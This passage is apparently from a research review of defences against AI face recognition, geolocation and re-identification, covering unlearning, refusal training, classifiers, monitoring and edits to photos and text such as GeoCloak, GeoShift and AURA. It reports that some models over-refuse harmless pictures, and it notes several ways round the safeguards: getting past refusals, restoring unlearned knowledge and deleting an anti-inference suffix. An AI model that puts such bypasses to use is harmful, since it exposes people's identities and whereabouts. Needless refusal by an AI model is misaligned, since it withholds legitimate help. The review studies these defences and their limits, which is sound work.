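Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In most methods, the developer trains the model further on a set of examples to forget, so that its old answers become less likely. The developer also tries to preserve the model's answers on a set of examples to keep. If someone wants a model to forget their face, the developer therefore usually needs photographs of them.

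Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, compared 13 unlearning methods on real faces. They chose ten celebrities whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, recognised reliably, and tried to make it forget three of them but still recognise the other seven. They then asked it to name the person in a photograph, or asked whether the photograph showed a particular person, yes or no. "Forgotten" is the share of questions about the three that the model failed, and "kept" is the share of questions about the seven that it answered correctly.

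| Method | Naming: forgotten | Naming: kept | Yes or no: forgotten | Yes or no: kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.7% | 81.1% | 2.0% | 99.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| SatImp | 20.7% | 98.4% | 0% | 99.9% |
| MMUnlearner | 100% | 86.9% | 59.0% | 99.3% |
| HFRU | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 99.4% |

Gradient ascent, which makes the old answers less likely, removed the three celebrities but also made the model useless on the other seven. SatImp preserved recognition of the seven but didn't remove any of the three. After MMUnlearner, the model seems to have forgotten the three, but it still confirms the name 41% of the time when someone supplies it. HFRU came close to doing what a developer would want. It changes only the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and penalises answers that contain the forbidden name. It also raised the naming score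 for the other seven from 81% to 99%, so it apparently made the model better at recognising them.

Three faces are very few, and *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which describes HFRU, acknowledges that each new application needs its own hand-made word lists and prompts. A developer might meet some individual removal requests this way but would struggle to cover everyone a large model can recognise.

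A model can also stop answering direct questions about a person but still answer indirect ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, taught six models about 60 invented people, each with 24 pictures and a set of written records, and then used seven unlearning methods to make the models forget up to five of them. With one version of MMUnlearner, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on direct questions about the five fell from 98.6% to 44.8%, while its score for the other 55 fell only from 100% to 93.7%. But it still answered 75.6% of questions about the five that relied on their relationships and other clues, compared with 24.4% for a model that had never seen the profiles.

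The direction of the question also mattered. For facts that the same model could originally retrieve in both directions, it could still supply the fact from the person's name in 40% of cases and the name from the fact in all of them. Identifying a stranger requires the second direction. An 8-billion-parameter model lost more information, with direct answers down to 14.3%, but its score for the 55 people whose information it was meant to retain fell to 64.0%.

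Sun and colleagues also warn that unlearning can make a model more likely to link two records of the same person. The evidence is weak because both records in every test pair belonged to the same person, so a model that had only become more likely to answer yes would also score higher.

Developers also have to decide what a model should say in place of a name it was trained to forget. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) write in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* that existing methods seldom specify this, and that the resulting models produce broken text, invent answers or refuse too much. An invented name may be worse than the true one, since it directs the user to the wrong person. Kim and colleagues instead trained models to describe what is visible, which is also what the blind users of Be My Eyes were asking for. Even a method that looks successful may only have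 hidden the knowledge, and Lin and colleagues found that other people can often restore it.

### Refusal training and context

Refusal training changes when a model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. It works best with a simple rule, such as the ban on naming faces, but identifying where a picture was taken needs a more flexible rule. In 2024, Mendes and colleagues proposed letting an administrator set how precise a model's answers may be, such as naming only the country or the city. This can work in a company with clear rules, but it applies the same limit to a holiday picture and a picture of a protest.

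*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge how precisely to reveal where a photograph was taken. The study used 1,200 real photographs, most of which showed something sensitive, such as a bystander, a child or a political event. People labelled each photograph with the most precise answer they thought appropriate: no useful location, the country or city, or the exact place. A photograph of a well-known landmark could get the exact place, while one of a protest should get no useful location. Two people independently labelled 200 photographs, and their labels agreed well.

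The researchers then asked 14 models where each photograph was taken. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives label counts for 1,198 of the photographs, and the last two rows below are calculated from those counts.

| | Too precise | Not precise enough | Matched the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% |
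| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| Refusing every time | 0% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Always naming the exact place | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed location information in 20.4% of the cases where people wanted the model to say nothing, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. But it also held back on many harmless pictures, so the two models matched the labels about equally often. They differ mainly in caution rather than judgement. The best score is only nine points higher than a model would get by always refusing. Some of the vague answers may also be due to a model not recognising the place.

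Models can judge the context somewhat better than their answers suggest. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 written guidelines and the three options, it picked the right level for 64.7% of the photographs. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in four small open-weight models. A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity just before it answered predicted the right level 54–59% of the time, while the models' answers were right 28–47% of the time.

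They used this to build a restriction that predicts the right level and then adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, which they call steering. The table compares this restriction with other measures on Llama-3.2-11B.

| Measure | Too precise | Not precise enough | Matched the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.7% | 20.6% | 38.7% |
| Written privacy policy in the instructions | 23.9% | 40.7% | 35.4% |
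| Steering | 28.0% | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| Further training on labelled examples | 12.3% | 27.2% | 60.5% |

The written policy reduced leaks but added about as many unhelpful answers, and slightly more answers were wrong overall. Steering reduced both leaks and unhelpful answers. Further training gave the best match of the four and reached 64.2% on another model, but it can damage unrelated abilities. On a third model, accuracy on general questions about pictures was 43.9% after further training, compared with 75.0% under steering.

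Chen and colleagues also tried steering on the Californian photographs that Luo and colleagues took, and report that it improved all four models. Even with steering, no model chose the right level for more than 44% of the pictures. The test's labels marked 65 of the 101 pictures as ones where the model should give no location, so a model that always refused would have scored 64%.

All these labels depend on the picture alone, which does not show whether a tourist or a stalker is asking. Asking the user for a reason does not help much, because a stalker can claim to be a tourist. Rules about content block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. For example, a ban on locating pictures with visible faces would block a selfie at the Eiffel Tower but allow a picture of somebody's empty house. A reporter checking footage of a protest needs the location that a model following the labels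 would withhold. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists this dual use among the main risks of AI geolocation. People can also get around refusals, so refusal rates measured on ordinary requests overstate the protection against a determined user.

### Classifiers, blurring and monitoring

A classifier is a separate program that inspects the request, the answer or both, and can block them. A developer can update the classifier without retraining the model, and can apply different rules to different customers. A classifier that inspects the answer can also catch a home address that the model should not have included.

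The steering system still has to judge from context how much detail is appropriate. It does this with a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, which was right 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 44.9% when the researchers asked the models to choose. OpenAI's safeguards for deep research scored much higher on the company's own prompts, but they combined a blocklist with new training, so the scores do not show how much the blocklist contributed. Fable 5.2's refusals differed between Claude Code and the programming interface, which suggests that the service around a model can matter a great deal.

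Developers can blur the faces in a picture before the model receives it, as Microsoft apparently did for its Bing chatbot in 2023. Unlike refusal training, blurring does not depend on how the user words the question. But the model keeps its ability to recognise faces and can still name people from the rest of the picture, as Kimi-K3 did. Blurring also removes information that harmless users need. *SituationalPriv*, a test built on 440 privacy-relevant images, makes a related criticism of earlier tests, some of which lowered image quality by blurring the sensitive parts. Blurring is of little use against geolocation, because the clues include the plants, the buildings and the light, and obscuring all of them would leave nothing to ask about.

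Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests from one user. It could flag someone who uploads forty photographs of the same woman and asks where she was in each, even though a single question about a photograph of a house is ordinary. It is the only one of these measures that could distinguish some stalkers from tourists. Monitoring usually takes effect after the model has answered, so it limits further harm but doesn't undo the first disclosure. It may also miss people who unmask accounts because, as Lermen and colleagues pointed out, each step looks ordinary.

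Rare offenders are also hard to identify. Suppose 100 of a million users are stalkers, and a monitor flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 stalkers and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is a stalker. Someone then has to read private conversations to tell them apart, so protecting other people from surveillance this way reduces the privacy of the developer's own customers.

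### Open-weight models

Classifiers, blurring and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies. Refusal training and unlearning remain in those copies because they change the model's parameters, but the user can alter the parameters again.

In February 2026, Lin, Pi and colleagues compared commercial assistants with a program they built on open-weight Qwen models. Claude and ChatGPT's deep research often refused to compile a profile of a named person. The researchers' program, given only a name, profiled ten members of their own team who had agreed to take part. In about an hour and a half per run, 81% of its claims were right and it found 73% of the verifiable facts. A human analyst reached 95% and 93% but needed more than four hours. The program's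 figures would probably be lower for most people, because researchers with public academic pages are easy targets. Even so, they are high enough to show that a refusal by Claude or ChatGPT does not stop someone with the skill to build such a program.

The value of restricting commercial models depends on how far open models lag behind them. The gap is wide for peer reviews, where DeepSeek's open model identified about one in twenty ICML reviewers and Fable 5.2 identified more than half. If Anthropic made Fable refuse reliably, most of those reviewers would be safer for now. There is no such gap for famous faces, because the open model Kimi-K3 already identifies them. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated the general lag at six to twelve months, so restricting a commercial model may protect an anonymous writer for only about that long. Filtering an open model's training data would protect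 writers for longer, because every copy of the model would lack the filtered knowledge, but its developer would have to choose to do this.

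## Altering photos and text before sharing them

Where a developer can't restrict a model, people can still change the photographs and comments they post, and platforms and publishers can do it for them.

### Why deleting metadata is not enough

Deleting a photograph's metadata is worthwhile because phones often store GPS coordinates there, which anyone who obtains the file can read. But a model can still sometimes work out the location from the scene itself. In *Not Where You Think*, Gemini-3-Flash placed a quarter of 525 outdoor photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, although none had metadata or showed famous landmarks.

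Covering the most revealing detail does not help much either. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a shopping street that a model correctly placed in Columbus, Ohio, mainly because of its Tiffany & Co. and Gucci shops. When they erased the Tiffany shopfront, the model used other clues and gave the same answer. When they added a plaque with the name José Martí, the model guessed Coral Gables, Florida, instead.

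Luo and colleagues got a similar result in their larger test. On 172 photographs, o3 named the right city 28.6% of the time, and 25.4% after they covered the best clue with a white patch. They also tried using Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter, to catch risky photographs, but it consistently labelled them as safe.

### GeoCloak: changing one clue

GeoCloak therefore tries to mislead the model, using o3 to plan and check the edits:

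1. o3 lists the clues to the location and rates the relevance of each from 0 to 1. GeoCloak picks the clue with the highest score, 0.8(1 − v) + 0.2r, where v is the share of the picture that the clue covers and r is its relevance.
2. o3 writes three instructions for that clue: remove it, replace it, or add something misleading.
3. One program outlines the area to change, and an image editor repaints it in three versions.
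4. o3 guesses the location of the original and of each version. GeoCloak keeps the version whose guess is furthest from the guess for the original.

The formula strongly favours small clues. A sign that covers 2% of the picture scores at least 0.78 even if it reveals nothing, while a shopfront that covers 30% can score at most 0.76. The ranking still helped, as o3 named the right city for 9.4% of the photographs when GeoCloak edited the top-ranked clue, compared with 16.3% when it edited a random one.

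Xu and colleagues took the 172 photographs from Luo and colleagues' Californian collection, using the pictures of people outside private homes and those with revealing reflections. They attacked the edited pictures with eight models, six of which appear here.

| Attacking model | Right city: original | Right city: edited | Right street: original | Right street: edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
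| o3 | 28.6% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.2% | 9.5% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.1% | 5.3% | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.6% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 0% |

The defence worked at least as well against models that weren't used to make it. Correct city guesses fell by two-thirds for o3 and by 71% to 91% for the other seven models, but all eight date from 2025 or earlier. The edits were also less effective on a second set, 600 street scenes from 60 cities around the world, where o3 still named the right city for 24.1% of the pictures, down from 58.0%.

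Xu and colleagues report these results by place, not by distance. In one example, the edit changed a model's guess from Abidjan, the correct city, to Bucharest, 5,243 km away.

Twenty volunteers rated 98.1% of the original pictures and 85.4% of GeoCloak's edits as natural. A rival method that alters pixels across the whole picture hid the city from o3 slightly better, with 7.5% correct guesses. But the volunteers rated only 2.4% of its pictures as natural, so few people would post them.

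### GeoShift: making the clues agree on a false place

GeoShift, the defence in *Not Where You Think*, changes several clues so that they all suggest the same wrong location. Its designers first studied how Gemini-3-Flash explained its successful guesses. When the model placed a picture within a kilometre, it cited signs in 69% of cases and small fixtures such as hydrants and bins in 66%. It relied more on plants, climate and landscape type for pictures it placed only roughly. An image editor can change a sign without making the rest of the picture look wrong, but it can't easily change the apparent climate that way.

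One of the published examples is a photograph of a tall ship in San Diego.

1. **Choosing a false location.** A model receives the photograph and its true location. It lists features that should stay the same, such as terrain and vegetation, and looks for another place that shares them. For the ship, it chose Sydney.
2. **Planning the edits.** The model lists small clues to the true location and decides how to make them fit the false one. It planned to change the ship's name from *Surprise* to *Endeavour*, the word "Berkeley" to "Sydney", the word "California" to "Australia" and the American flag to an Australian one.
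3. **Making the edits.** An image editor repaints the chosen areas. A program then adds a faint watermark with a false place and date, in this case "Sydney, New South Wales 2023-11-15".

The attacking model then placed the ship in Sydney. This picture was fairly easy to defend because so much of the evidence was writing that an editor could replace. The edited photograph is now false, but image-quality scores don't reflect this because it still looks much like the original. The falsehood may be acceptable in a holiday post, but not in a news report or an advertisement for a flat.

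The researchers tested GeoShift on all 525 photographs, with two models as attackers and two as defenders. Qwen3-VL-30B is an open-weight model that they ran on their own hardware.

| Attacker | Defender | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | None | 25.7% | 58.5% | 9 km |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-VL-30B | 9.3% | 25.7% | 229 km |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 3.8% | 12.0% | 1,156 km |
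| GPT-5-mini | None | 17.0% | 48.4% | 29 km |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-VL-30B | 5.5% | 18.1% | 523 km |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | 2.5% | 9.1% | about 1,500 km |

With Gemini as the defender, guesses within a kilometre fell by 85% for both attackers, so the defence transferred to GPT-5-mini without loss. But both attackers are small, cheap models, and a stronger one might detect more of the edits.

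Gemini's edits were also less visible than Qwen's. They typically changed pixels by about 5 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 27 for Qwen's (average scores of 33.8 and 19.6 decibels, respectively, on a standard measure of pixel differences). Defending a picture with Gemini took 36 seconds and cost about 6.5 cents.

GeoShift still fails on some pictures. In 65% of the failures, the attacker noticed that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones. In the rest, the picture contained something too distinctive to disguise with small edits. Attackers can also ask for three candidate locations instead of one. For GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of pictures with a guess within 25 km of the true location from 9.1% to 27.1%. The researchers point out that only one of the three guesses had to be that close, but a stalker could easily check all three.

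Neither study tested a stalker who already knows roughly where the victim lives. Someone who knows that the photographer lives in California can ignore the Australian flag and ask where in California the ship might be. Several pictures of the same place also conflict with each other if each suggests a different false city. The GeoShift paper proposes giving them all the same false location, but any old, unedited pictures would still conflict with it.

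Platforms could run such a defence when users upload pictures. At GeoShift's price, altering a million pictures would cost about $65,000, and many users would object to a platform falsifying their photographs. The researchers also suggest a tool that only warns users when a picture contains revealing details. This seems a better default, because users can then crop the picture, edit it or decide not to post it.

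### Rewriting text until the guesses fail

Ordinary text anonymization tools mask names, addresses and other fixed kinds of information, so they miss other clues, much as metadata removal does. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who walked over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark appeared in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona.

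Their method, adversarial anonymization, uses one model to find such clues and another to rewrite them. The first guesses personal attributes from the text. The second receives these guesses and removes or generalises the wording behind them. The first model then tries again on the new version:

tᵢ₊₁ = R(tᵢ, G(tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the text after i rounds, G is the guessing model and R is the rewriting model. The process stops when the guesses fail or after a fixed number of rounds.

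The researchers tested this on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier experiment. GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial anonymizer had masked them. Three rounds of adversarial anonymization with GPT-4 reduced the figure to 45.3%, and five rounds reduced it to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments for five rounds without seeing any guesses, the figure was about ten percentage points higher than when it saw them.

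The method was best at hiding the most identifying details. After three rounds, GPT-4 guessed the city correctly in 1.3% of cases, versus 24.6% with Microsoft's tool. GPT-4 still got the country right in 46.1% of cases. Some of the remaining guesses relied on stereotypes about the topic, which only a change of subject would prevent.

In a separate study, 50 people rated how well anonymized versions of invented comments preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.79 after one round of anonymization to 0.67 after three, compared with 0.47 for Microsoft's tool.

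Later work has tried to fix different weaknesses. People may not want to send private text to a company to anonymize it, but according to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), the method tends to destroy the usefulness of the text when small local models run it. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to rewrite the text, attack it and judge how much meaning remains. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that attributes can still be guessed from rewritten text, especially those with few possible values, such as gender. It adds a short suffix that makes a model refuse to guess, though an attacker who recognises the suffix could presumably delete it.

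### Rewriting against search agents

The Reddit test covered eight attributes that the researchers had chosen beforehand, but an unusual project or hobby can identify someone just as well. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests several anonymization methods on 53 of the Anthropic interviews, all of which a search agent had already linked to a person or a small group. The paper's own method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify each interviewee. It then masks the risky passages, writes several sets of replacements and chooses the set that reveals least.

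The table gives the range across three attacking models. "Information kept" is the share of pairs, each joining a fact about the interviewee to a finding from the interview, that a reader could still recover.

| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
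| Adversarial anonymization | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word changes, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

When AURA used only the original eight attributes, it protected about as many people as adversarial anonymization did, so its privacy advantage comes mainly from finding the right details to hide. The detailed instructions for a single rewrite protected fewer people than the short ones, possibly because they also specified what to preserve. The method in the last row has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but at that setting it left nothing useful to read.

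### The problem of later models

Someone can alter a photograph or text only before other people copy it, but an attacker can try again on the copies with every new model. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this using Fawkes, a tool downloaded more than 500,000 times. Fawkes made small changes to photographs so that face recognisers trained on them would fail to recognise the person later. It came out in July 2020, and a recogniser released the following March defeated it. An improved Fawkes could protect new photographs but not those companies had already collected, which were enough to recognise people because faces change slowly.

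Fawkes exploited weaknesses in particular recognisers, which later recognisers may not share. GeoCloak and GeoShift change the evidence in the scene, so their protection should last longer. But a false clue protects a picture only until a model detects that it doesn't fit the rest of the scene. If an edit removes a house number from every copy of a picture, even a better model can't read the number, though it may infer more from the remaining clues.

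Wen and Li tested two generations of models on the same altered text. They replaced true details in 143 of their artificial interviews with plausible false ones and gave the results to search agents. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 15.4% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 46.2% at its highest reasoning setting, slightly more than the 42.0% that the older model identified from the unaltered interviews. The gap is partly due to the older model's small size. But some of the reasoning models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors, and better models will probably do this more often.

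New web pages can also turn a harmless detail into an identifying one years after someone posts it. Li and colleagues therefore advise publishers to test a dataset against several attacking models and to tell participants about the remaining risk. A publisher could go further and give access only to approved researchers, which would let it stop granting access if a new model breaks the protection.

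How long the protection needs to last depends on what the item reveals. Luo and colleagues describe the risk as temporary when a picture shows someone in a public place and persistent when it shows a home. An edit that misleads models for a year may be enough for a selfie in a café, but a family may live in the same house for decades. Xu and colleagues did not test GeoCloak on the collection's pictures of private homes. GeoShift's test set included 150 residential scenes, but the two models used as attackers already have successors.
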